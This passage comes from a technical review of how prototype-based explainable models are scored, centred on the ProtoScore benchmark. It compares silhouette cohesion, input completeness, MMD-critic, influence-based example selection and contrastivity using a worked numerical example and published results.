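For MAP, the outliers lowered cohesion slightly or not at all in the original models and by up to 0.12 in the new ones, which is the expected direction. For MSP, they raised cohesion in three of the four original models. Covariate complexity didn't change for MAP, but among the MSP models it rose from 0.61 to 0.68 in one and fell from 0.78 to 0.74 in another. Monke and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmark responds in a generally predictable way is too generous for the cohesion of MSP models, since adding noise to the data should not make a latent space look better organised.

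A likely explanation is that all clusters have equal weight. ProtoScore rebuilds its reference clusters from the altered data, and k-means tends to put distant outliers in a cluster of their own. This cluster is far from the others, so its centroid can have a silhouette close to 1. If four clusters average 0.5, adding a fifth with a silhouette near 1 raises the average to about 0.6, even if it holds only a handful of recordings. If the average were taken over points instead, outliers making up 3% of the data, each with a silhouette of 1, would directly raise an average of 0.5 by only 0.015.

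Monke and colleagues don't report the clusters, so this is still a guess, but another of their scores supports it. For MSP model 3, the share of reference clusters with a nearby prototype fell from 0.33 to 0.11 when the outliers were included. No fraction with a denominator below nine rounds to 0.11, so ProtoScore must have used at least nine clusters for the dataset's four signal shapes.

### Evidence from single-cell biology

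Biologists have used the silhouette to compare latent spaces for longer than explainability researchers have, and on a much larger scale. Single-cell studies measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Cells from different laboratories or donors form different batches, and technical differences between batches can hide biological ones. Integration methods produce embeddings meant to mix the batches while keeping cell types apart. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) examines the two silhouette scores biologists use to judge these embeddings.

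The first score treats each cell type as a cluster, averages the silhouette over cells and rescales it with (s + 1)/2. Rautenstrauch and Ohler point out that a score of 0.5 then means the cell types overlap, which is undesirable. The second score treats each batch as a cluster. Batches should overlap, so this score averages 1 − |s| within each cell type. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found this second use in 66 publications in the Nature Portfolio journals alone.

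Both scores depart from the silhouette's original purpose of choosing between clusterings of one dataset, because the clusters come from labels and the comparison runs across different embeddings. Rautenstrauch and Ohler used two-dimensional simulations to show what can go wrong:

- They generated clusters that were all well separated but differed in width and distance. The scores differed, although every version told the cell types apart equally well.
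- They let batch effects distort the cell types into irregular shapes. Radically different embeddings got identical scores.
- They placed samples of one cell type in groups, with overlap inside each group and a wide gap between groups. The batch score was at its maximum although the batch effect was plain to see.

The last failure, the nearest-cluster problem, is that the b term uses only the nearest other cluster. A sample that overlaps with a single neighbouring cluster therefore has a silhouette near 0, even if all the other samples are far away.

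The next tests used real data to compare embeddings with no integration, crude integration and full integration. The nearest-cluster problem appeared again in bone marrow cells from four donors at two sites, where embeddings with stronger batch effects even got better batch scores. The cell-type scores for no integration and crude integration hardly differed. In an atlas of 584,944 healthy lung cells, the batch score ranked the embeddings correctly but with small differences, while the cell-type scores for crude and full integration were about the same. In an atlas of 51,367 breast cells, the batch score reversed the correct order, so the worst embedding scored best. The cell-type score ranked them correctly, probably because the breast cell types are well separated even before integration.

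The silhouette's bias toward compact clusters still matters when scoring prototypes. If the distance within every pair in the running example grows from 2 to 4 while the centroids stay in place, cohesion drops from 0.90 to 0.80, yet a prototype at each centroid would still be the nearest one to the same points. The trouble with irregular shapes applies less, because ProtoScore's k-means step cuts an elongated or curved class into rounder pieces. The silhouette suits these pieces, though they may not correspond to real groups in the data.

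The nearest-cluster problem hardly applies to cohesion, because when the aim is separation, overlap with one other cluster is enough to confuse a classifier and should lower the score. For the same reason, one of the proposed remedies would be harmful here. Rautenstrauch and Ohler fix the batch score by computing b over the cells of all other clusters instead of the nearest one, and call the result BRAS. With that change, the example in which class B lies on top of class A would have a cohesion of 0.86 instead of 0.

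Their other remedies are more useful. To measure batch mixing, they recommend CiLISI, which measures how many batches are present among a cell's near neighbours of the same type. An evaluator of prototypes could instead check whether the near neighbours of an embedding share its class. To measure how well cell types separate, they cluster the embedding without labels and compare the result with the labels, using the adjusted Rand index or a similar measure, normalized mutual information. Both measures ranked the embeddings as expected in all their datasets. The adjusted Rand index would need care with prototypes, because it penalises a class that forms two clean clusters. Purity, the share of points that carry the majority label of their cluster, wouldn't penalise such a class.

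### Other internal indices

The silhouette is one of many internal measures. The table compares it with three alternatives on the four pairs of the running example and on the evenly spaced class that k-means splits in two.

| Measure | Four pairs | Evenly spaced class | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, mean over points | 0.79 | 0.47 | higher |
| Davies–Bouldin | 0.20 | 0.50 | lower |
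| Calinski–Harabasz | 167 | 8 | higher |
| Silhouette with a density-based distance | 0.75 | 0 | higher |

The Davies–Bouldin index adds the average radii of two clusters and divides the sum by the distance between their centroids. It takes the highest such ratio for each cluster and averages these values over all clusters. In the running example, each radius is 1 and neighbouring centroids are 10 apart, which gives 0.2. The index is quick to compute and easy to read, but it assumes round clusters, as the silhouette does, and has no upper limit.

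The Calinski–Harabasz index, also called the variance ratio criterion, includes a correction for the numbers of points and clusters, which makes it hard to use as a benchmark score. Duplicating every embedding in the running example would raise the index from 167 to 500 without changing the geometry.

Simpson and colleagues also compared the measures on clusterings that all had the same number of clusters, so that only the placement of the points differed. The mean correlation with the external ranking was 0.68 for Calinski–Harabasz, 0.56 for the silhouette and 0.24 for Davies–Bouldin. The silhouette's correlation was 0.71 on data with up to 25 dimensions but 0.27 on data with more. Where the true clusters overlapped, it was only 0.19, compared with 0.51 for Calinski–Harabasz. Simpson and colleagues warn that external measures are unreliable when the number of clusters is fixed, so the exact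 figures may be off. The silhouette may still be the wrong choice for poorly trained models, where clusters often overlap.

Density-based indices instead define a cluster as a dense region of any shape, surrounded by sparse space. Beer, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, illustrate the difference with rings of points. The silhouette scores a k-means clustering that cuts the rings into wedges higher than the correct clustering, which keeps each ring whole. Their index, DISCO, keeps the silhouette's formula but replaces the straight-line distance. To measure the new distance between two points, it finds the path between them whose longest step is as short as possible, and takes the length of that step. Steps in sparse regions count as longer.

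In the running example, the step within a pair is 2 and the step to the next pair is 8, so the silhouette with this distance is 6/8 for every point. In the evenly spaced class, every step is 1, inside the two halves and between them, so the silhouette is 0. No other measure in the table exposes the forced split so clearly. (Both values leave out a point's distance to itself, as the ordinary silhouette does.)

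DISCO can also score points that a clustering leaves out as noise, and it scores them highly if they lie in a sparse region far from every cluster. ProtoScore has no noise category, so k-means must assign every outlier to a cluster. An older density-based index, DBCV, compares the widest gap inside a cluster with the narrowest gap between clusters. Beer and colleagues found that reordering the data can change DBCV's result, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to be reproducible. DISCO doesn't have this problem, and *Fast and Memory-Light Evaluation of Density-Based Clusterings with the DISCO Index* (2026) describes a package that makes it available in R.

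Prototypes fit a density-based view less easily, though. The centroid of a ring-shaped cluster lies in its empty middle, so the ring needs several prototypes along its length. Estimating density also takes many points, and a class as small as ECG200's abnormal heartbeats doesn't have enough. DISCO would be useful as a second check on whether the k-means clusters have real gaps between them.

### Classes that training has tightened

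Some cohesion is a by-product of training, which moves the classes apart. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described an extreme form of this, which they named neural collapse. They kept training image classifiers that no longer made errors on the training data. In the last layer before the output, the embeddings of each class shrank towards their mean, and the class means moved towards equal distances from one another. With one cluster per class, such a network would have a silhouette close to 1, however varied the inputs in each class were.

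Because ProtoScore splits every class, a network close to full collapse would get a mediocre cohesion score, even though its classes are very far apart relative to their size. The silhouette doesn't depend on scale. If a class shrinks evenly around its mean, the distances within each half and between the halves shrink by the same factor. A tiny round class in four dimensions therefore still scores about 0.63 after rescaling, the same as a large one.

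Even without collapse, training can raise cohesion by separating classes that overlap. The five MSP models on ECG200 fit this pattern. Their classification losses, which training tries to reduce, are 0.12, 0.24, 0.64, 0.75 and 1.48, and their cohesion scores, in the same order, are 0.73, 0.73, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.39. Five models is a small sample, but cohesion never rises as loss increases, and on Wafer and StarLightCurve the MSP model with the highest loss also has the lowest cohesion. For a method like MSP, which trains its classifier and its latent space together, cohesion adds little information beyond the loss.

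ProtoScore also computes cohesion on the model's training data. In 2022, Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran reported that neural collapse often occurs on the training data but not on the test data. A model can therefore have tight clusters for training recordings and much looser ones for new recordings. FordB would be a good dataset for checking this because its test recordings are noisier. Computing the score on the test set as well would take little extra work.

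High cohesion doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Wang and Ye describe two models, one with widely separated clusters and a few errors at the borders, the other with no errors but less space between its clusters. The first can have the higher silhouette. ProtoScore's results on SAWSINE show a similar mismatch between cohesion and labels. Four of the five MAP models give an input and its prototype the same label in 99% of cases, and their cohesion lies between 0.59 and 0.69. Three of the four MSP models do so in only about 50% of cases, with a cohesion between 0.74 and 0.77. The different numbers of dimensions probably explain part of the gap in cohesion, but a user couldn't tell from the higher scores that the labels often differ.

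Very tight classes are undesirable for prototypes. If training pulled all abnormal heartbeats to a single point, several prototypes of that class would decode to nearly the same signal, and a user couldn't see that the class contains different conditions. The decoder in Li's design discourages this because it can't reconstruct different heartbeats from identical embeddings.

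## Measuring how well prototypes represent the data

A latent space can have tidy clusters while the prototypes sit in the wrong places. ProtoScore checks their placement with input completeness, one of the two criteria that Monke and colleagues added to the Co-12. It is the share of reference clusters that have a prototype near the middle. A prototype p represents a cluster with centroid μ if

‖p − μ‖ < average distance from the cluster's members to μ

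In the running example, the clusters are {0, 2}, {10, 12}, {20, 22} and {30, 32}, and every member is 1 away from its centroid. A prototype must therefore lie less than 1 from a centroid to count. Prototypes at 1, 11 and 21 count. A fourth prototype at 25 is 4 away from the centroid at 21 and 6 away from the one at 31, so the last cluster has no representative and the score is 3/4.

There is no partial credit for being close, so moving the fourth prototype from 25 to 29.9, right next to the embedding at 30, would leave the score at 0.75.

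The test can also reject prototypes that are real data points. Prototypes at 0, 10, 20 and 30 are all real embeddings, so they satisfy ProtoScore's premise that a prototype is or resembles a data point. They still score 0, because each lies exactly 1 from its centroid and the formula requires a distance below 1. Pairs are an extreme case, but even in a large, round, bell-shaped cluster, only a little more than half of the members are closer to the centroid than average. A recording picked at random from such a cluster would therefore pass the test about half the time. This puts methods that show users real cases, as ProtoPNet does after its projection step, at a disadvantage to methods that show averages.

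The average distance in a cluster with one member is 0, so no prototype can represent it. The misplaced embedding at 21 formed a fifth reference cluster by itself, so the score would be at most 4/5 however good the prototypes were.

### How the clusters change the score

A prototype at 1.8 is 0.8 from the centroid of {0, 2}, so it passes. Suppose further training tightens that cluster to {0.5, 1.5}. The average distance falls to 0.5, and the same prototype fails. The latent space has improved and the prototype is still only 0.3 from the nearest embedding (it was 0.2 before), but the score has dropped. (If the prototype had moved inwards along with the data, to 1.4, it would still pass.)

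Monke and colleagues report this trade-off between cohesion and input completeness, and give MAP on Wafer as an example. The four models have cohesion scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.73 and input completeness scores of 0.00, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.50. The last three fit the pattern, but the first has low cohesion and the worst possible completeness. The Wafer results therefore hardly demonstrate the effect, although the formula guarantees that it exists.

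The number of clusters matters too. If each prototype represents at most one cluster, a model with four prototypes and seven reference clusters can't score above 4/7, or 0.57. This probably explains all of MAP's results on ECG200, where each model has four prototypes:

| MAP model on ECG200 | Input completeness | Fraction that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 4/6 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4/6 |
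| 4 | 0.57 | 4/7 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 4/7 |

Monke and colleagues state the counts only for model 1, which has six clusters, four of them represented. The fractions for the other models are inferred, but they are the only ones that fit if each model has at least four clusters and at most four count as represented. If these fractions are right, every prototype in all five models passed the test. Model 2 then outranks model 5 only because k-means and the silhouette, which together set the number of clusters, gave five clusters for model 2 and seven for model 5. A benchmark could also report the share of prototypes that represent some cluster, which would show this because it would be 1.00 for all five models.

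Unlike tight clusters, loose ones raise input completeness. The first MAP model on FordB has a perfect input completeness of 1.00, even though its cohesion is only 0.50 and its correctness of 0.54 is hardly better than chance. Input completeness is also high across MAP's nine models on FordA and FordB, averaging 0.86, compared with 0.66 on ECG200 and 0.44 on Wafer, where the latent spaces have more structure.

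One likely reason is geometric. If a class forms a single round, bell-shaped cloud and k-means cuts it through the middle, the centre of the cloud is about 0.8 standard deviations from the centroid of either half. In MAP's 20 dimensions, the average member is about 4.3 standard deviations from its centroid, so a single prototype at the centre is well within that distance and represents both halves. In one dimension, the same prototype represents neither half, as with the class at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a prototype at 1.5. Real embeddings are evidently less round, because five of the nine Ford models score 0.75, which this simple picture wouldn't predict.

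The formula also ignores which class a prototype belongs to. If class B overlaps class A, at 1, 3, 11 and 13, two prototypes at 1.5 and 11.5 are within 0.5 of all four centroids. Input completeness is 1.00, even though the classes are mixed and neither prototype could explain why an input belongs to one class rather than the other. High completeness therefore means little unless cohesion is also high.

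### Scoring k-means prototypes against k-means clusters

MAP averages 0.74 on input completeness across all six datasets, and MSP averages 0.21. Twelve of the 26 MSP models score exactly 0, including four of five on ECG200 and four of five on StarLightCurve, compared with one of the 28 MAP models. Monke and colleagues explain the zeros on ECG200 by saying that the prototypes are farther from the centroids than the clusters are wide, but this only restates the formula. It is harder to tell whether MSP's prototypes are unrepresentative. Its diversity penalty spreads them out, and they may well end up at the edge of the data. But MAP's prototypes and the reference clusters both come from k-means, which gives MAP a scoring advantage unrelated to how useful its prototypes are to users.

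The circularity is easiest to see in KMEx, which follows ProtoScore's procedure almost step for step. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) keep a trained classifier's encoder unchanged. They run k-means on each class's training embeddings, use the centroids as prototypes, and replace the classifier's last stage with a rule that assigns each input to the class of its nearest prototype. Users see the training image closest to each centroid. If ProtoScore found the same clusters, every prototype would coincide with a reference centroid, and input completeness would be 1.00 whatever the encoder had learned, provided no cluster had only one member.

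MAP's advantage is smaller because it doesn't run k-means class by class. One MAP model scores 0 on Wafer, so k-means alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

K-means prototypes could still deserve a high score, but testing that requires evidence from outside the clustering. Gautam and colleagues provide some, most simply by measuring accuracy. KMEx classifies using only distances to its prototypes, and on seven image datasets its accuracy stays within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. Prototypes in worse positions give much lower accuracy. When Gautam and colleagues replaced k-means with a variant that repeatedly splits the data in two, accuracy on a dataset of sketches fell from 86.6% to 26.4%.

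They also count "ghosted" prototypes, which are not the nearest prototype to any training input. A ghosted prototype appears in the explanation of the model but never explains a case. KMEx had none on any dataset, as expected, since k-means centres almost always have members. In a version of ProtoPNet with whole-image prototypes, between 16% and 70% of the prototypes were ghosted. Checking for ghosted prototypes is a much weaker test than input completeness. The prototype at 25 in the running example isn't ghosted, because it is the nearest one to the embeddings at 30 and 32, and a nearest-prototype model would use it to explain both.

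To measure diversity, Gautam and colleagues take each prototype's similarities to all the prototypes, including itself, and turn them into shares that add up to 1. They then compute the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they are spread, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A value near 0 means each prototype resembles only itself. KMEx scores 0.000 on six datasets and 0.026 on the seventh, the best results overall.

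Those zeros are less impressive than they look, because the shares depend on the scale of the latent space. With the negative distance as similarity, two prototypes 1 apart have an entropy of 0.84. If every distance grows tenfold, the entropy drops below 0.001, although the arrangement is the same. The measure also uses each model's own similarity function, so it measures how far a model meets its own standard. Gautam and colleagues say that it is suitable only for internal evaluation.

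Their external check is more convincing. The models classified faces as male or female in CelebA, a dataset of photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Gautam and colleagues replaced each prototype with its closest training photograph and counted how many attributes the set captured. ProtoPNet stayed at 32 attributes from 12 prototypes onwards, whereas KMEx kept capturing more as they added prototypes. They also compared how attributes correlated in the prototypes and in the training data. KMEx's correlations moved steadily closer to the training data's with more prototypes, and ProtoPNet's were the furthest off.

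So k-means prototypes seem to cover differences that people can name. But a set of randomly drawn photographs would also cover more attributes as it grew, and would be the natural baseline. Nobody has reported a check of this kind for MAP or MSP. SAWSINE would allow one, since it has four known signal shapes and one could see which of them appear among the decoded prototypes.

### Measures without reference clusters

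An evaluator can compare the prototypes with the embeddings directly, without using the reference clusters. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, describes several families of methods for selecting prototypes, and each has a built-in measure of representativeness. K-medoids methods, like k-means, keep the distances from the data to the nearest centre small, but they use real data points as centres. Set-cover methods look for a few points that cover a large dataset, for example so that every data point lies within a fixed radius of one of them. A third family compares the distribution of the prototypes with that of the data.

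ProtoScore's confidence score belongs with the first family:

confidence = exp(−average distance from an embedding to its nearest prototype)

For the prototypes at 1, 11, 21 and 25, six embeddings are 1 away from the nearest prototype and the other two are 5 and 7 away, so the average distance is 2.25. If the last prototype moves to 31, the average falls to 1. Unlike input completeness, the average distance shrinks gradually as the prototype approaches the cluster that lacks one.

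Monke and colleagues observe that confidence and input completeness tend to rise together, as expected of two measures of the same thing. But an MSP model on Wafer has a confidence of 0.90 and an input completeness of 0, and the perfect MAP model on FordB has a confidence of only 0.41. The exponential makes confidence depend on the scale of the latent space, so a model whose embeddings all lie close together gets high confidence wherever its prototypes lie among them.

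Li's two regularizers, R₁ and R₂, can also serve as measures after training. R₂ resembles confidence but squares the distances. For two embeddings at 0 and 2, a prototype anywhere between them has an average distance of 1. The average squared distance is 1 at the centroid but 1.64 at 1.8, so the centroid scores better on R₂. R₂ is the k-means objective divided by the number of embeddings. Scoring MAP with R₂ would remove the reference clusters but keep the circularity, since k-means searches for prototypes that minimize R₂.

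R₁ instead measures the distance from each prototype to the nearest embedding, and it is the only one of these measures that scores real data points better than averages. It does not measure coverage, but it would help settle the question about MSP. Prototypes with low R₁ and zero input completeness lie close to real recordings but not in the middle of a cluster, and a user might still find them good examples. If their R₁ is high, they resemble nothing in the data. R₁ also changes with scale, so it would have to be compared with typical distances between neighbouring recordings.

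### Maximum mean discrepancy and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced MMD-critic, which selects prototypes with a measure of the difference between two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel, a function that gives two points a similarity close to 1 if they are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) sets out, the squared MMD combines three averages:

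MMD² = average similarity between prototypes − 2 × average similarity between prototypes and data + average similarity between data points

Each average includes every pair, and the first and last also include each point's similarity to itself. The first term raises MMD² when prototypes crowd together, the middle term lowers it when prototypes lie where the data are dense, and the last term doesn't depend on the prototypes. MMD-critic starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the data point that lowers MMD² the most.

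The table shows the measures for four sets of prototypes in the running example. For MMD², the similarity of two points at distance d is exp(−d²/8).

| Prototypes | Input completeness | Average distance | R₁ | R₂ | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 11, 21, 31 (the centroids) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1, 11, 21, 25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30 (real embeddings) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.05 |
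| 1, 11, 21, 31, 31 (one duplicate) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

The real embeddings score worst on input completeness. Every other measure ranks them above the set with a prototype at 25, which is surely the better ranking, because that set leaves a whole cluster without a good example. The last row adds a second prototype at 31, which gives the user nothing new. All the measures except MMD stay the same, so only MMD can detect this redundancy.

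Using MMD instead of k-means avoids having to choose k, but the evaluator must then choose the kernel's width, which is also difficult. If the kernel is very wide, all similarities are close to 1 and any set of prototypes seems to represent the data well. If it is very narrow, even a prototype close to an embedding counts as far away.

The silhouette is only loosely similar to the MMD-critic score. MMD compares the prototypes with the data, but the silhouette measures cohesion, or closeness within groups, without using the prototypes. Monke and colleagues call the two scores similar because both improve with cohesion and with distance between groups.

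Kim and colleagues argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough, and that users also need "criticisms", which are data points the prototypes represent badly. In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) associates prototypes with majorities in the data and criticisms with minorities. MMD-critic selects as criticisms the points whose average similarity to the data differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes. With prototypes at 1, 11, 21 and 25, the difference is largest for the embedding at 32, whose average similarity is 0.20 to the data and almost 0 to the prototypes.

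In a pilot study with human subjects, Kim and colleagues found that the prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about the data. ProtoScore has no criterion for criticisms. If a model showed a doctor four typical heartbeats and one unlike any of them, the fifth would lower the model's score, because compactness falls with every example added. Input completeness would not rise to compensate unless the unusual heartbeat happened to lie near a centroid.

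### Representativeness as agreement of outputs

Some authors use "representative" in a different sense altogether. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define the non-representativeness of a set of examples as

non-representativeness = (1/N) Σ loss(y*, f(x)), over the N examples x

Here y* is the prediction that the examples should explain, and f(x) is the model's output for an example. The score is low when the model's output for every example is close to y*. It measures faithfulness to the model, and is most similar to correctness in ProtoScore, which also compares outputs. It does not measure coverage, so six copies of the same handwritten 4 would have a perfect score if the model confidently recognised that 4.

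For this reason, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez pair it with a diversity score based on the distances between the examples in the input space. They compared three selection methods on rotated handwritten digits, using a network with 92% accuracy and six prototypes per digit. ProtoDash is another method from the MMD family.

| Method | Non-representativeness (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
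|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.04 | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 11.01 |

The order in one column is the exact reverse of the order in the other. The k-medoids prototypes for the digit 4 all have an open top and fairly thin strokes, and someone who saw only these might conclude that every 4 has both features. MMD-critic included a 4 with a closed top. ProtoDash's set is the least representative of the three by the definition above, because it chose digits suggesting that the network may confuse 7 with 2 or 4 with 5. Those digits would be useful to someone looking for the cause of the network's errors.

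Showing more prototypes doesn't resolve the conflict. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez found that the methods became more alike in diversity as the sets grew, while their average representativeness hardly changed. They recommend k-medoids for faithful explanations and ProtoDash for general ones. K-medoids would almost certainly score better on input completeness, because it puts its prototypes near the middle of clusters.

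### Small groups and the weight of a prototype

Whether a set of prototypes represents the data also depends on how much a small group should count. Suppose 90 of a class's 100 embeddings lie around 0 and 10 lie around 10, and there are two prototypes. If both are near 0, the average distance to the nearest prototype is only about 1, because 90 of the embeddings are close to a prototype. Input completeness drops to 0.50, because it counts clusters regardless of their size. This is a strength for medical data, where a rare heart condition matters to a doctor even if it accounts for 3% of the recordings.

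The weakness is that a cluster of stray recordings counts as much as any other cluster. This probably explains why one MSP model's input completeness fell when Monke and colleagues added outliers to SAWSINE, although the model's prototypes hadn't changed.

Prototypes can also have unequal weights. In k-medoids, each data point in effect gives its weight to the nearest prototype, so the prototype near 0 would stand for 90% of the class and the one near 10 for 10%. In *UniPROT*, Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found consistently skewed weights when they ran k-medoids on a standard set of photographs. They argue that people find weighted prototypes hard to interpret, and that skewed weights disadvantage minority classes, whose prototypes tend to get low weights.

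UniPROT gives every prototype the same weight and measures representativeness by optimal transport, which finds the smallest possible total of weight times distance moved when shifting the prototypes' weight onto the data. Finding the best set of prototypes under this rule is hard, so Chanda and colleagues reformulate the problem so that a simple algorithm, adding one prototype at a time, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. They report that UniPROT represents minority classes better on imbalanced image data without losing accuracy on the majority, and that it improves the training of language models on text from unbalanced domains.

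However, giving prototypes equal weight doesn't automatically protect a minority. In the example with 90 and 10 embeddings, prototypes at 0 and 10 each carry half the weight. The one at 10 needs only a tenth of the total weight for its own group, so the other four tenths must move a distance of 10, for a weighted distance of 4. With two prototypes near 0, only one tenth must move that far, for a weighted distance of 1, so this pair scores better. MMD, which also weights prototypes equally, ranks the pairs the same way. The minority benefits if the prototypes have to match a balanced target, with half the weight on each group, because the pair at 0 and 10 then has a weighted distance of 0. Giving the groups equal weight is a choice, which ProtoScore implicitly builds in by counting every reference cluster once.

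### Selecting examples for a single output

All these measures score a set of prototypes meant to describe a whole dataset or class. A related problem is explaining one model output with a few training examples. Influence methods estimate how much each training document contributed to an output. Language models have made the problem pressing because, for them, these methods rank thousands of documents, too many to read. The usual solution is to show the top few.

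*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tests how well a selection of documents explains a model's output. Its score measures how closely a weighted average of the selected documents' gradients reproduces the output's gradient. A text's gradient describes how the model's parameters would change if it trained on that text. The score is in decibels, where 0 means that the selection does no better than a gradient of zero, and each 10 decibels means a tenfold change in the squared error.

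The experiment used three fine-tuned small language models, with ten documents selected for each of 1,000 test cases. The documents ranked most influential by DataInf, one of the influence methods, scored −22.9 decibels, while random documents scored −2.6. Highly influential documents are often outliers that affect every output, and they tend to repeat one another. Ranking documents by the words they share with the test case did far better, at 22.2 decibels.

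Schoenegger and Roth then added a reward for coverage. Their rule measures how similar each of the 100 top-ranked documents is to the closest document selected so far, and favours additions that raise the total. This is much like R₂, but with similarity in place of squared distance. Combining coverage equally with word overlap raised the score from 22.2 to 30.0 decibels, while coverage alone reached only 15.5. For a single output, then, representativeness helps when added to relevance but is a poor substitute for it.

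The score needs careful interpretation because the *least* influential documents scored −0.1 decibels, higher than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth think this is reasonable, because such documents are the least likely to push the model away from its output. Another possible explanation, less favorable to the score, is that the weights must add up to 1, so large unrelated gradients make the reconstruction worse while tiny ones leave it close to zero. A selection that tells the user nothing would then score higher than a misleading one. The score was more predictive among selections above 0 decibels, where it had a correlation of 0.58 with how much a training step on the selected documents supported the original output, compared with 0.09 over all selections.

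Filtering out the outliers has a drawback, though it seems the obvious remedy. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) studies training examples that the model finds hard to classify because they look partly like another class. On photographs of dogs and fish, the standard influence method used 9.5% of the training images when it showed two examples per explanation, and it repeatedly chose ambiguous images. A variant that penalises such examples used 36.6%, and the average similarity between an image and its explanation rose from 0.50 to 0.74.

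To test faithfulness, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a collection of text messages, for instance that every message in French is spam. They confirmed that the model had learned the rules, then measured the share of examples in an explanation that the rule applied to. The share was 76% for the standard method and 20% for the variant. The variant's share was lower because its penalty had removed the hard messages, which were the ones that revealed the rule.

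Prototype scores that reward central positions create a similar pressure. In latent space, a French message labelled as spam might lie between the ordinary spam and the ordinary messages, far from every centroid. Choosing it as a prototype would add nothing to input completeness, but it might be the only example that lets a user discover what the model has learned.

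## Measuring contrast between prototypes and between classes

Monke and colleagues score contrastivity on the assumption that prototypes distinguish the classes better the farther apart they lie. The score is the mean Euclidean distance over all pairs of the M prototypes:

contrastivity = Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ / (M(M − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

In the running example, the prototypes at 1, 11, 21 and 25 form six pairs, with distances of 10, 20, 24, 10, 14 and 4, so contrastivity is 13.67. (Raw distances have no upper limit, so the published scores, which lie between 0 and 1, must involve some rescaling.)

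The contrastivity formula ignores class. If class A has prototypes at 1 and 11 and class B has prototypes at 21 and 25, the mean distance between prototypes of different classes is 17. If A instead has 1 and 21, and B has 11 and 25, that mean falls to 12. Contrastivity is 13.67 in both cases because the four positions are the same.

A practical reason for leaving class out is that MAP's prototypes are k-means centres that don't belong to any class, and Li's network lets every prototype contribute to every class. But an evaluator could give each prototype a class by decoding it and running the result through the classifier, as ProtoScore already does when it computes correctness.

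### Duplicates and outliers

Even without classes, the mean distance over all pairs is a poor guide to whether the prototypes differ. The table compares this mean with the shortest distance between any two prototypes.

| Prototypes | Mean distance | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 11, 21, 31 (the centroids) | 16.67 | 10 |
| 1, 11, 21, 25 | 13.67 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 31, 31 (two duplicates) | 20.00 | 0 |
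| 6, 21, 31, 100 (after adding an outlier) | 48.67 | 10 |

The set with two duplicates shows the user only two different cases, yet it has a higher contrastivity than the four centroids. Crowding the prototypes at the two ends of the data is the best way to raise the mean distance. The duplicates are easy to detect from the shortest distance between prototypes. Gee and colleagues' diversity penalty for MSP also uses the closest prototypes, so on this point the training objective is better designed than the contrastivity score.

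The last row adds a ninth embedding at 100. K-means with four centres now spends one of them on the outlier and has to merge two of the original pairs, for example {0, 2} and {10, 12}, with a centre at 6. The prototypes represent the data worse than before, but contrastivity almost triples. Something similar may have happened in Monke and colleagues' outlier test. When they retrained their models on data with 3% outliers, contrastivity "generally improved". (Adding outliers only for the evaluation changed nothing, since the score doesn't use the data.)

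ProtoScore's results also give little reason to prefer distant prototypes. On SAWSINE, the MAP model trained for one epoch has a contrastivity of 0.70, the highest for any of the two-class datasets, but it gives an input and its prototype the same label in only 74% of cases. After fifty epochs, this agreement has risen to 99% and contrastivity has dropped to 0.30. On ECG200, contrastivity also falls, from 0.43 to 0.30, as agreement rises from 69% to 88%. Monke and colleagues noticed that the ECG200 prototypes move closer together during training. On FordB, contrastivity rises with training, from 0.49 to 0.58, but agreement stays near chance.

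The two highest contrastivity scores on ECG200, 0.49 and 0.46, belong to MSP models with an input completeness of 0 and a covariate complexity of 0.50. A covariate complexity of 0.50 probably corresponds to a silhouette of 0, which would mean that these prototypes are on average no closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They are far from one another but also far from the center of any group of heartbeats.

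Monke and colleagues also report that contrastivity tends to rise with continuity, the score for stability under noise, because noise is less likely to change an input's nearest prototype when the prototypes are far apart. Whether this holds depends on where the embeddings are. Prototypes at 11 and 21 have their midpoint at 16, well away from every embedding, so slight noise doesn't change any input's nearest prototype. Prototypes at 11 and 33 are more than twice as far apart, but their midpoint is at 22, exactly on an embedding. The slightest noise can then switch the nearest prototype, and the switch lowers the continuity score more because continuity measures the distance between the old prototype and the new one. The MSP models on Wafer fit the reported pattern fairly well, but on FordB, the MSP model with the highest contrastivity has the lowest continuity.

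### Distances between and within classes

QuanProto, the library by Schlinge and colleagues, separates the two things that ProtoScore's mean runs together. It uses cosine distance:

d(p, q) = 1 − (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

It ranges from 0 to 2, and vectors at right angles are 1 apart. Let K be the number of classes and Pₖ the set of prototypes for class k. The two measures are

between-class distance = (1/K) Σₖ mean of d(p, q), over p in Pₖ and q outside Pₖ

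within-class distance = (1/K) Σₖ mean of d(p, q), over different p and q in Pₖ

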